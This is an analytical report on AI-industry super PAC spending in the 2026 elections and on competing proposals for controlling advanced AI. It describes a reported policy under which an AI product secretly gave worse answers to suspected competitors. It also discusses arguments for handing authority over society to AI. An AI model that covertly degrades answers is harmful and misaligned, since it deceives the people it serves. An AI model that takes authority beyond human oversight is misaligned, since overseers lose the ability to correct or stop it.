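Investors and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched the super PAC network Leading the Future in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its American Mission PAC supports Republicans and its Think Big PAC supports Democrats.

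Public First was set up a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit that received $20 million from Anthropic. Its affiliated super PACs include Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Amodei gave $1 million to a third, Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

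Accounts of Anthropic's donations seem to conflict. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), reports that the company gave the nonprofit millions on condition that none of it went to elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* shows that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026. The condition may apply only to a later gift, since the Reuters story Sledge links to is dated 22 July. Such a condition also has limited effect, because money given for other purposes lets the nonprofit spend more of its unrestricted funds on campaigns.

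Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million in reserve, while Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million combined. A newer group, Guardrails Alliance, had nearly $400,000. Democratic organisers founded it with money from technology workers, and it campaigns for safety rules, workers' rights and less election spending by AI billionaires. It is the closest thing in this contest to a super PAC for the anti-corporate left.

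### The fight over Alex Bores

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent about 42% of that on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan, with Public First backing him and Leading the Future attacking him.

News outlets disagree about the cost. Rogelberg (2026) gives the highest total, in the Fortune article *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

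| Source | For Bores ($ million) | Against Bores ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, The Intercept | About 13, by subtraction | About 8, taken from Stan | 21.3 |
| Stan, The Next Web | About 15 | More than 8.1 | About 23 |
| Rogelberg, Fortune | 19 | 8 | 27 |

The outlets nearly agree on the spending against Bores, so most of the gap must be in the spending for him. This is probably because Sledge counts only the two networks, whereas Rogelberg counts "pro-safety AI super PACs", which could include other groups. Neither article gives a list that would settle it.

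Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future, which had targeted Bores, was on the winning side and may have helped defeat him. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same agenda as Bores. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Nobody can say how many votes the money changed. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that they will face political consequences if they regulate AI without the industry's approval, and Public First promises to protect those who do.

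### What happened in November

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated a week before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He and the campaign finance experts he interviewed say the networks held back because public anger over data centres and jobs had made AI money embarrassing for candidates to receive.

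Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting cited by Stan. Its only large spending on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

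AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though his company's president was one of Leading the Future's main donors.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported. That looks more like a good night for Democrats than a verdict on AI regulation, so Public First claimed too much when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought, but they concerned buildings rather than frontier models.

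### Why win rates mislead

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, was the model for the AI networks. After the election, its spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were. Her totals differ slightly from Fairshake's.

| Fairshake's races | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
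| Its candidate was a likely or clear favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

The 91% win rate mostly measures how many favourites Fairshake chose to support. If it had stayed out of all 74 of those races, nearly all the same people would presumably have won. If it had also backed 100 candidates in safe seats with $1,000 each, its win rate would have risen to about 96% without changing who sat in Congress. Its record is worse when measured in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

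The same problem affects any claim about the AI networks, because they also put money into safe seats. One workable rule, used in White's tracker, *Election results*, is to treat a race as competitive only if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning toward one party, rather than likely or certain. Even results in competitive races can mislead, because donors may choose candidates who are already gaining ground, and the money may narrow a candidate's loss without preventing it.

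### What the money might buy instead

Supporting a sure winner does little to change who sits in Congress, but it may be a cheap way to gain the winner's goodwill. A legislator in a safe seat could return a donor's calls for decades. Donors don't need to spend anything to stop a bill if a politician drops it for fear of what happened to Bores. White suggests that much of these networks' influence comes from such fear, and that their public losses have reduced that fear.

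Low public interest gives donors room to influence AI policy. The share of Americans who named AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled between December 2025 and October 2026 in Navigator's polls, but only to 21%, far behind inflation at 61%. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that Rogelberg cites, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. A member of Congress who ignores voters on AI will probably lose few votes, but a donor with billions of dollars at stake will notice being ignored. Stigler described the same pattern in the airlines, but with AI, rich donors have paid for both sides.

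By October, Congress had passed no law regulating AI. It might not have passed one even without the super PACs, since it passes few major laws on anything. As long as Congress does nothing, frontier developers face no new federal rules, so Leading the Future can lose its biggest bet on a close general election race and still get part of what it wants. But the state laws it set out to override also remain in force, which suits Public First.

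## Who should control advanced AI, according to the main proposals?

While Congress does not act, companies make most decisions about frontier AI, subject to a few state laws and informal pressure from the White House. Some company leaders dislike this arrangement. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Amodei is uneasy about the role of private firms, though he prefers joint governance to leaving AI to the government alone.

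Five of the main proposals would keep people in charge of advanced AI, through private companies under public rules, national ownership, a project shared among allies, wide distribution, or a system in which many centres of power can block one another. A more radical proposal would give some decisions to AI itself.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to compare the proposals by distinguishing the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. At present, companies build the models and decide what to release, outside evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. The paper argues that an institution controls AI only if identifiable people in it can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, and must answer for failing to do so.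 It also calls for companies to admit if nobody has ever used or tested the power to stop AI.

### Private companies under public rules

Companies could keep owning and building the models while a public body set conditions for the dangerous ones. Amodei's November plan is one version of this, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a gradual version that borrows from nuclear controls. Companies would first tell the government about planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and eventually need permission to train or release the riskiest models, much as rocket companies need permission to launch. The rules would apply only above a computing threshold, set so that they covered just the few companies at the frontier. Companies that refused to comply could lose access to advanced chips.

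The regulator would make the final decisions about dangerous models, and companies would decide everything else, including prices and, in most cases, whom to sell to. The public would have to trust the regulator to understand the models and to stand up to their makers. Asawa and Gonzalez point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that nearly everyone with close knowledge of frontier models works for a frontier company, so officials have few neutral people to ask. Money is part of the reason. According to Segal, the US government invested about $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in fiscal 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

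Regulators find it even harder to stand up to companies that fund them. Hassabis's July plan proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. It would test new models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, and models would eventually have to pass before release in the United States. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) considers this far better than the government's improvised interventions of 2026. But she objects that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Her example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

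The comparison is a little unfair to FINRA. Federal law requires brokers to join such a body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, whereas Facebook's board had no government backing. An AI standards body could be funded by the industry and still be hard to ignore if it had similar legal backing, which Congress would have to provide.

### National ownership

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that society can't leave it to "oligarchs". Much of his evidence comes from the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman adds that outsiders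 can't see into the laboratories and so can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to raise the companies' share prices.

He is less fair to Anthropic's draft bill. Its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is for blocking a model in advance and doesn't make smaller harms legal, but he reads it as permission to harm up to 50 people.

An American president probably couldn't nationalise the AI companies without Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize steel mills on his own during the Korean War. Congress could vote to buy the companies, or fund a single national project and forbid anyone else to train frontier models. The government might then own the laboratories and pay contractors to run them, as it did with the factories that made material for the first atomic bombs.

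The president or a board created by Congress would make the final decisions. The main danger of the proposal is that voters would have to trust the present government and every later one, since each would inherit the same laboratories. Anthropic could at least refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the director of a state laboratory who refused might be fired the same day.

Supporters can answer that voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and that courts and legislators can already investigate public bodies. An independent board with fixed terms, like the one that runs the Federal Reserve, would also reduce the president's direct control. These are good answers if the project is reasonably open. But outsiders might see even less of a secret military project than they now see of the companies, which would leave Ackerman's complaint about visibility unanswered.

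### A project shared among allies

Belfield would spread ownership across several countries. In a paper he finished in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, he proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together at highly secure sites. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, increase their investment in stages and merge the remaining frontier projects into it. They would then seek agreements with rival countries.

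Cost is one reason to share. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Belfield calculates that a training run in 2030 could take 10,000 times as many, draw 5 gigawatts of power and require hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. His plan assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing. If developers found a way to train frontier models cheaply, or on many scattered computers, much of the reason for the plan would disappear.

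Governments could also use access to computing as a bargaining tool. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect each country's controls, and countries without approved controls could not import advanced chips. A few governments could enforce a chip agreement more easily than nuclear export controls, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export restrictions has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

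Belfield thinks a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single country or by large technology companies. Much depends on how the partners vote. If each partner can veto a use of the model, a would-be dictator in one country needs the others' consent. But if "US-led" means that the US government decides, the allies have to trust it almost as much as they would with a purely American project. They have recent reason to be careful, because customers abroad also lost access when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June.

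Countries outside the partnership have a stronger complaint, because they would face inspections and limits on chips without a vote. China might also see the project as an attempt to gain a permanent lead. Belfield would leave agreements with rivals until last, and points out that international nuclear controls also took decades to build. Decades may be too long if AI advances as fast as its developers expect.

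### Open weights and public research computing

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks fear of misuse has led people to accept too much concentration of power in AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need a few companies' consent to do important work. For example, Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski is troubled that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

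Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He admits that the commons would have a smaller budget than the largest companies, but he hopes that working with less would push its researchers toward methods the companies overlook. He may profit from a more open field, because Databricks helps businesses build on open models.

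A research commons would share computing power among researchers, though its managers could still turn some away. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone get a copy. The developer can't undo that decision, and the public then has to trust every user.

American companies disagree about whether to publish their models' weights. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argue that American developers should publish more weights or risk losing customers to Chinese companies, nearly all of which publish theirs. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its strongest models closed, and Anthropic has released none. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that people who fear losing control of AI might trade away too much liberty for safety and leave a handful of companies or people in charge, an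 argument that supports open weights more than OpenAI's practice does.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, holds that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and can't be made safe. Asawa and Gonzalez favour open science, but they accept that nobody has a way to enforce safeguards on weights after their release. They also observe that open frontier models won't exist unless someone pays to train them. Weaker open models would avoid the danger but leave the strongest AI with the few companies that already control it.

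Supporters of openness can reply that secrecy also creates safety risks. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes, and that AI needs the same scrutiny. And once a foreign developer has published an equally capable model, an American company that withholds its own does little to keep those abilities from criminals. But this last argument doesn't apply to abilities that no open model has yet, which are the ones people worry about most.

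Asawa and Gonzalez think there are alternatives to unsafe AI and consolidated power. They want new nonprofit institutions that do frontier research, train scientists and advise governments. Trusted researchers could examine a closed model's inner workings in a secure setting, under rules the company did not write. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this arrangement to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in exchange for explaining how their inventions work.

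Asawa and Gonzalez concede that frontier companies arguably began with similar aims and then took investors' money because research was so expensive. The two hope to avoid a repeat through permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists. But a legislature can cut next year's budget, and donors have influence of their own. Whoever chose the trusted researchers would also become a new gatekeeper, though perhaps with a weaker commercial interest.

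### Many centres that can block one another

Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, takes the American Constitution as his model. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that the framers set one power against another so that none could dominate, rather than spreading power as widely as possible. He wants to prevent both a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others and one in which a single company or oligopoly controls the economy. OpenAI would be an obvious member of any such oligopoly. Ball writes that these views are his own.

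In an arrangement of this kind, a company might build a model, an independent laboratory test it and a public body approve its release, and any of them could stop it. Nobody would hold the final decision alone. The public would have to trust the different bodies to stay independent of one another, and arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each of three bodies wrongly approves one dangerous request in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of dangerous requests that gets past all three is:

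0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three rely on the same company's test results, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share could be close to 20%.

Vetoes also stop good projects. If each body wrongly blocks one safe request in ten, the share of safe requests that fails is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271, or about 27%

A country with three vetoes may therefore fall behind one with none. Ball's principles suggest a partial answer, which is to require collective action only for a small class of serious risks and otherwise leave people free to use AI as they like.

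Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company could start on its own by publishing who is responsible for each consequential decision, how long it takes to build a model, and how long it takes to check one. If a company finished a new model every 60 days and a proper check took 90, after 360 days it would have built six models and checked four. Later, a contract could give an outside supervisor the power to stop a model, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that publishing this information would not stop anything by itself, but it would show everyone where a veto was missing.

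Stanger would give more power to institutions outside government and industry. People would have to prove their identity to use AI's most dangerous abilities, and everything else would stay open to all. Public libraries and other local bodies would run small AI systems with limited computing power and an expiry date. Users could move their history between providers, as they do with a telephone number. Stanger estimates that a full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The yearly cost is 1.4% to 2.1% of the $700 billion she cites for large cloud companies' spending on infrastructure this year. The network would give people an alternative to the big companies, but libraries could not stop those companies from training dangerous models.

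In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes letting a citizens' assembly set the pace of development, independently of companies and national governments. Taiwan tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2024, when its digital ministry recruited 447 citizens by lottery to discuss how platforms should handle deepfake scams. Support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs, and within months the government had put some of the participants' concerns into law. Taiwan's assembly had a government to carry out its advice, but a global one would have to persuade many governments, including some that don't let their own citizens vote freely.

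In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose extending checks and balances to AI systems themselves, alongside people, states and businesses. They argue that some systems already influence society so much that the law should treat them as centres of power, though they don't claim that AI is a person.

### Passing decisions to AI

Letting AI govern is a very different proposal from checking its power. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a group in San Francisco that considers a handover to AI one of the better outcomes. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. The idea has some appeal if the AI really is fully aligned, because every human arrangement leaves power with people who may abuse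 it, and a wiser ruler with no wish to do so might govern better.

This is a large assumption. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get a chance to consent. People would have to trust both the AI and whoever declared it safe. A developer at a large AI company who expects a handover told her it was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and still thought it much better than everyone dying.

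Ball calls this resignation a "silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry largely accepts that machines will replace people as the driving force in society, because people in it think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball "despises" the idea, and he argues that its believers would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That is fair evidence about the past few years, but it doesn't show much about what more capable AI would do. Ball conceded this, saying that if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

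### The dispute between Axios and Amodei

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

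Executives at rival companies had already criticised handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

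Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that, as in old arguments about autocracy, faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. In his view, Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

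Mills collected earlier remarks by Amodei that fall on both sides of his distinction. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society has had time to adapt, which could mean only self-driving cars. In 2024 he predicted that AI would lead scientific projects and give orders to human researchers. That is authority over people, though a university could take it back. He came closest to describing government in an essay from the same year, which imagined an economy where AI distributes resources according to what it thinks worth rewarding in people. He presented this as one possible future and suggested that the AI's judgments could derive from human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if AI would decide better.

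The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address these remarks, though he pointed to other essays in which he had supported democratic oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the reply consistent with Amodei's public record and calls Axios's framing uncharitable. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. There is better evidence that some people at Anthropic favour a handover than that Amodei does. The executives who criticised the idea also compete with Anthropic for customers, which gives them a reason to draw attention to it.

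### When does a task become authority?

Suppose a city council lets AI run its water pumps. The council has delegated a task, because it still sets the standards for pressure and purity, engineers can switch the AI off, and voters can replace the council. If the AI also set those standards, the price of water and its own budget, and nobody could overrule it, the council would have ceded authority to govern the water supply, even if it continued to meet.

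Many real cases will fall between these two. The council might keep the legal right to overrule the AI but lose all the engineers who understand the pumps. According to Castro, Harari's greatest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time. Amodei's distinction is sound, but it doesn't show when a long series of delegated tasks amounts to a handover.

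The most important task may be AI research itself. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times, and it speeds up work on the next model. Amodei accepts that this process may need limits and that people should supervise it. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, wants companies to tell the government how much of this work they have automated. These reports would help outsiders notice a gradual handover while they could still object.

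Five days after Amodei accused his rivals of using empty phrases, Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence can become. AI companies would agree on the limits and add safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). To work, the agreement would need a way to measure how far AI exceeds people, and probably someone other than the companies to enforce it.

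Mowshowitz believes that most AI companies dislike handing control to AI but have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of just as bad, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people could stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI, although he doesn't expect this to succeed on the current path. The social scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are sceptical of the premise, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even AGI would not make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible.

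### A model that finds serious software flaws

Suppose a developer finishes a model that finds 1,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals, banks and power companies use. The software's makers can fix 20 flaws a day, so they need 50 days. If criminals get the same model on day 30, the number of flaws they can still exploit is:

1,000 − (20 × 30) = 400

A delay helps only if the people who can fix the software have the model. If the early users can fix only 700 of the 1,000 flaws, the other 300 stay open however long the delay lasts.

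The problem is real, although these numbers are invented. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of the public. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that a private firm made such an important decision alone. By October frontier AI had found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, and a hacker had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites.

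| Arrangement | Who gets early access | Who can refuse | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under public rules | Customers the developer chooses, within the regulator's limits | The developer, and the regulator before release | The developer in court, and the regulator before the legislature |
| National ownership | Government agencies, then companies they select | The government | Elected leaders, if the public finds out |
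| Allied project | Partner governments and companies they nominate | Any partner with a veto, or Washington if it decides alone | A joint board, perhaps with no single court above it |
| Open weights | Everyone | The developer before release, and nobody afterwards | Mainly the people who misuse the model |
| Many centres | Software makers and vetted researchers | Any body with a veto | A named person at each body |
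| Handover to AI | Whomever the AI chooses | The AI | Perhaps nobody |

A private developer has a commercial reason to give its best customers early access to a model. A regulator could require the developer to include the volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program. Without that requirement, the volunteers might never get access, and a hospital attacked as a result might find it had no legal right to protection.

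A state project could organise software repairs across a whole country, but officials would be tempted to keep some flaws secret for spying. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, and a month later other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. Partners in an allied project would feel the same temptation, although any whose hospitals used the software would have a reason to object to keeping the flaw secret.

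With open weights, a small hospital could check its software on the first day, but a criminal could check it too, while all 1,000 flaws were still unfixed. The developer could avoid most of the harm from criminals by waiting 50 days to publish the weights. But during those 50 days it would decide who got access, as the developer of a closed model does. A research commons could help in the meantime by letting vetted scientists use the model on the commons' computers.

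If three bodies each took ten days, one after another, to approve early access, the software's makers would lose 30 days in which they could have fixed 600 flaws. The bodies could agree in advance to give the makers immediate access and to use their vetoes only on wider release. A hospital they turned away could then ask a named person to explain the decision.

AI could help under any of these arrangements by sorting the flaws and warning the software's makers, following rules that people set and could change. In a full handover, AI would also decide which countries' hospitals to protect first and which flaws to keep secret. If it left a hospital off the list by mistake, the hospital could appeal only to that same AI.
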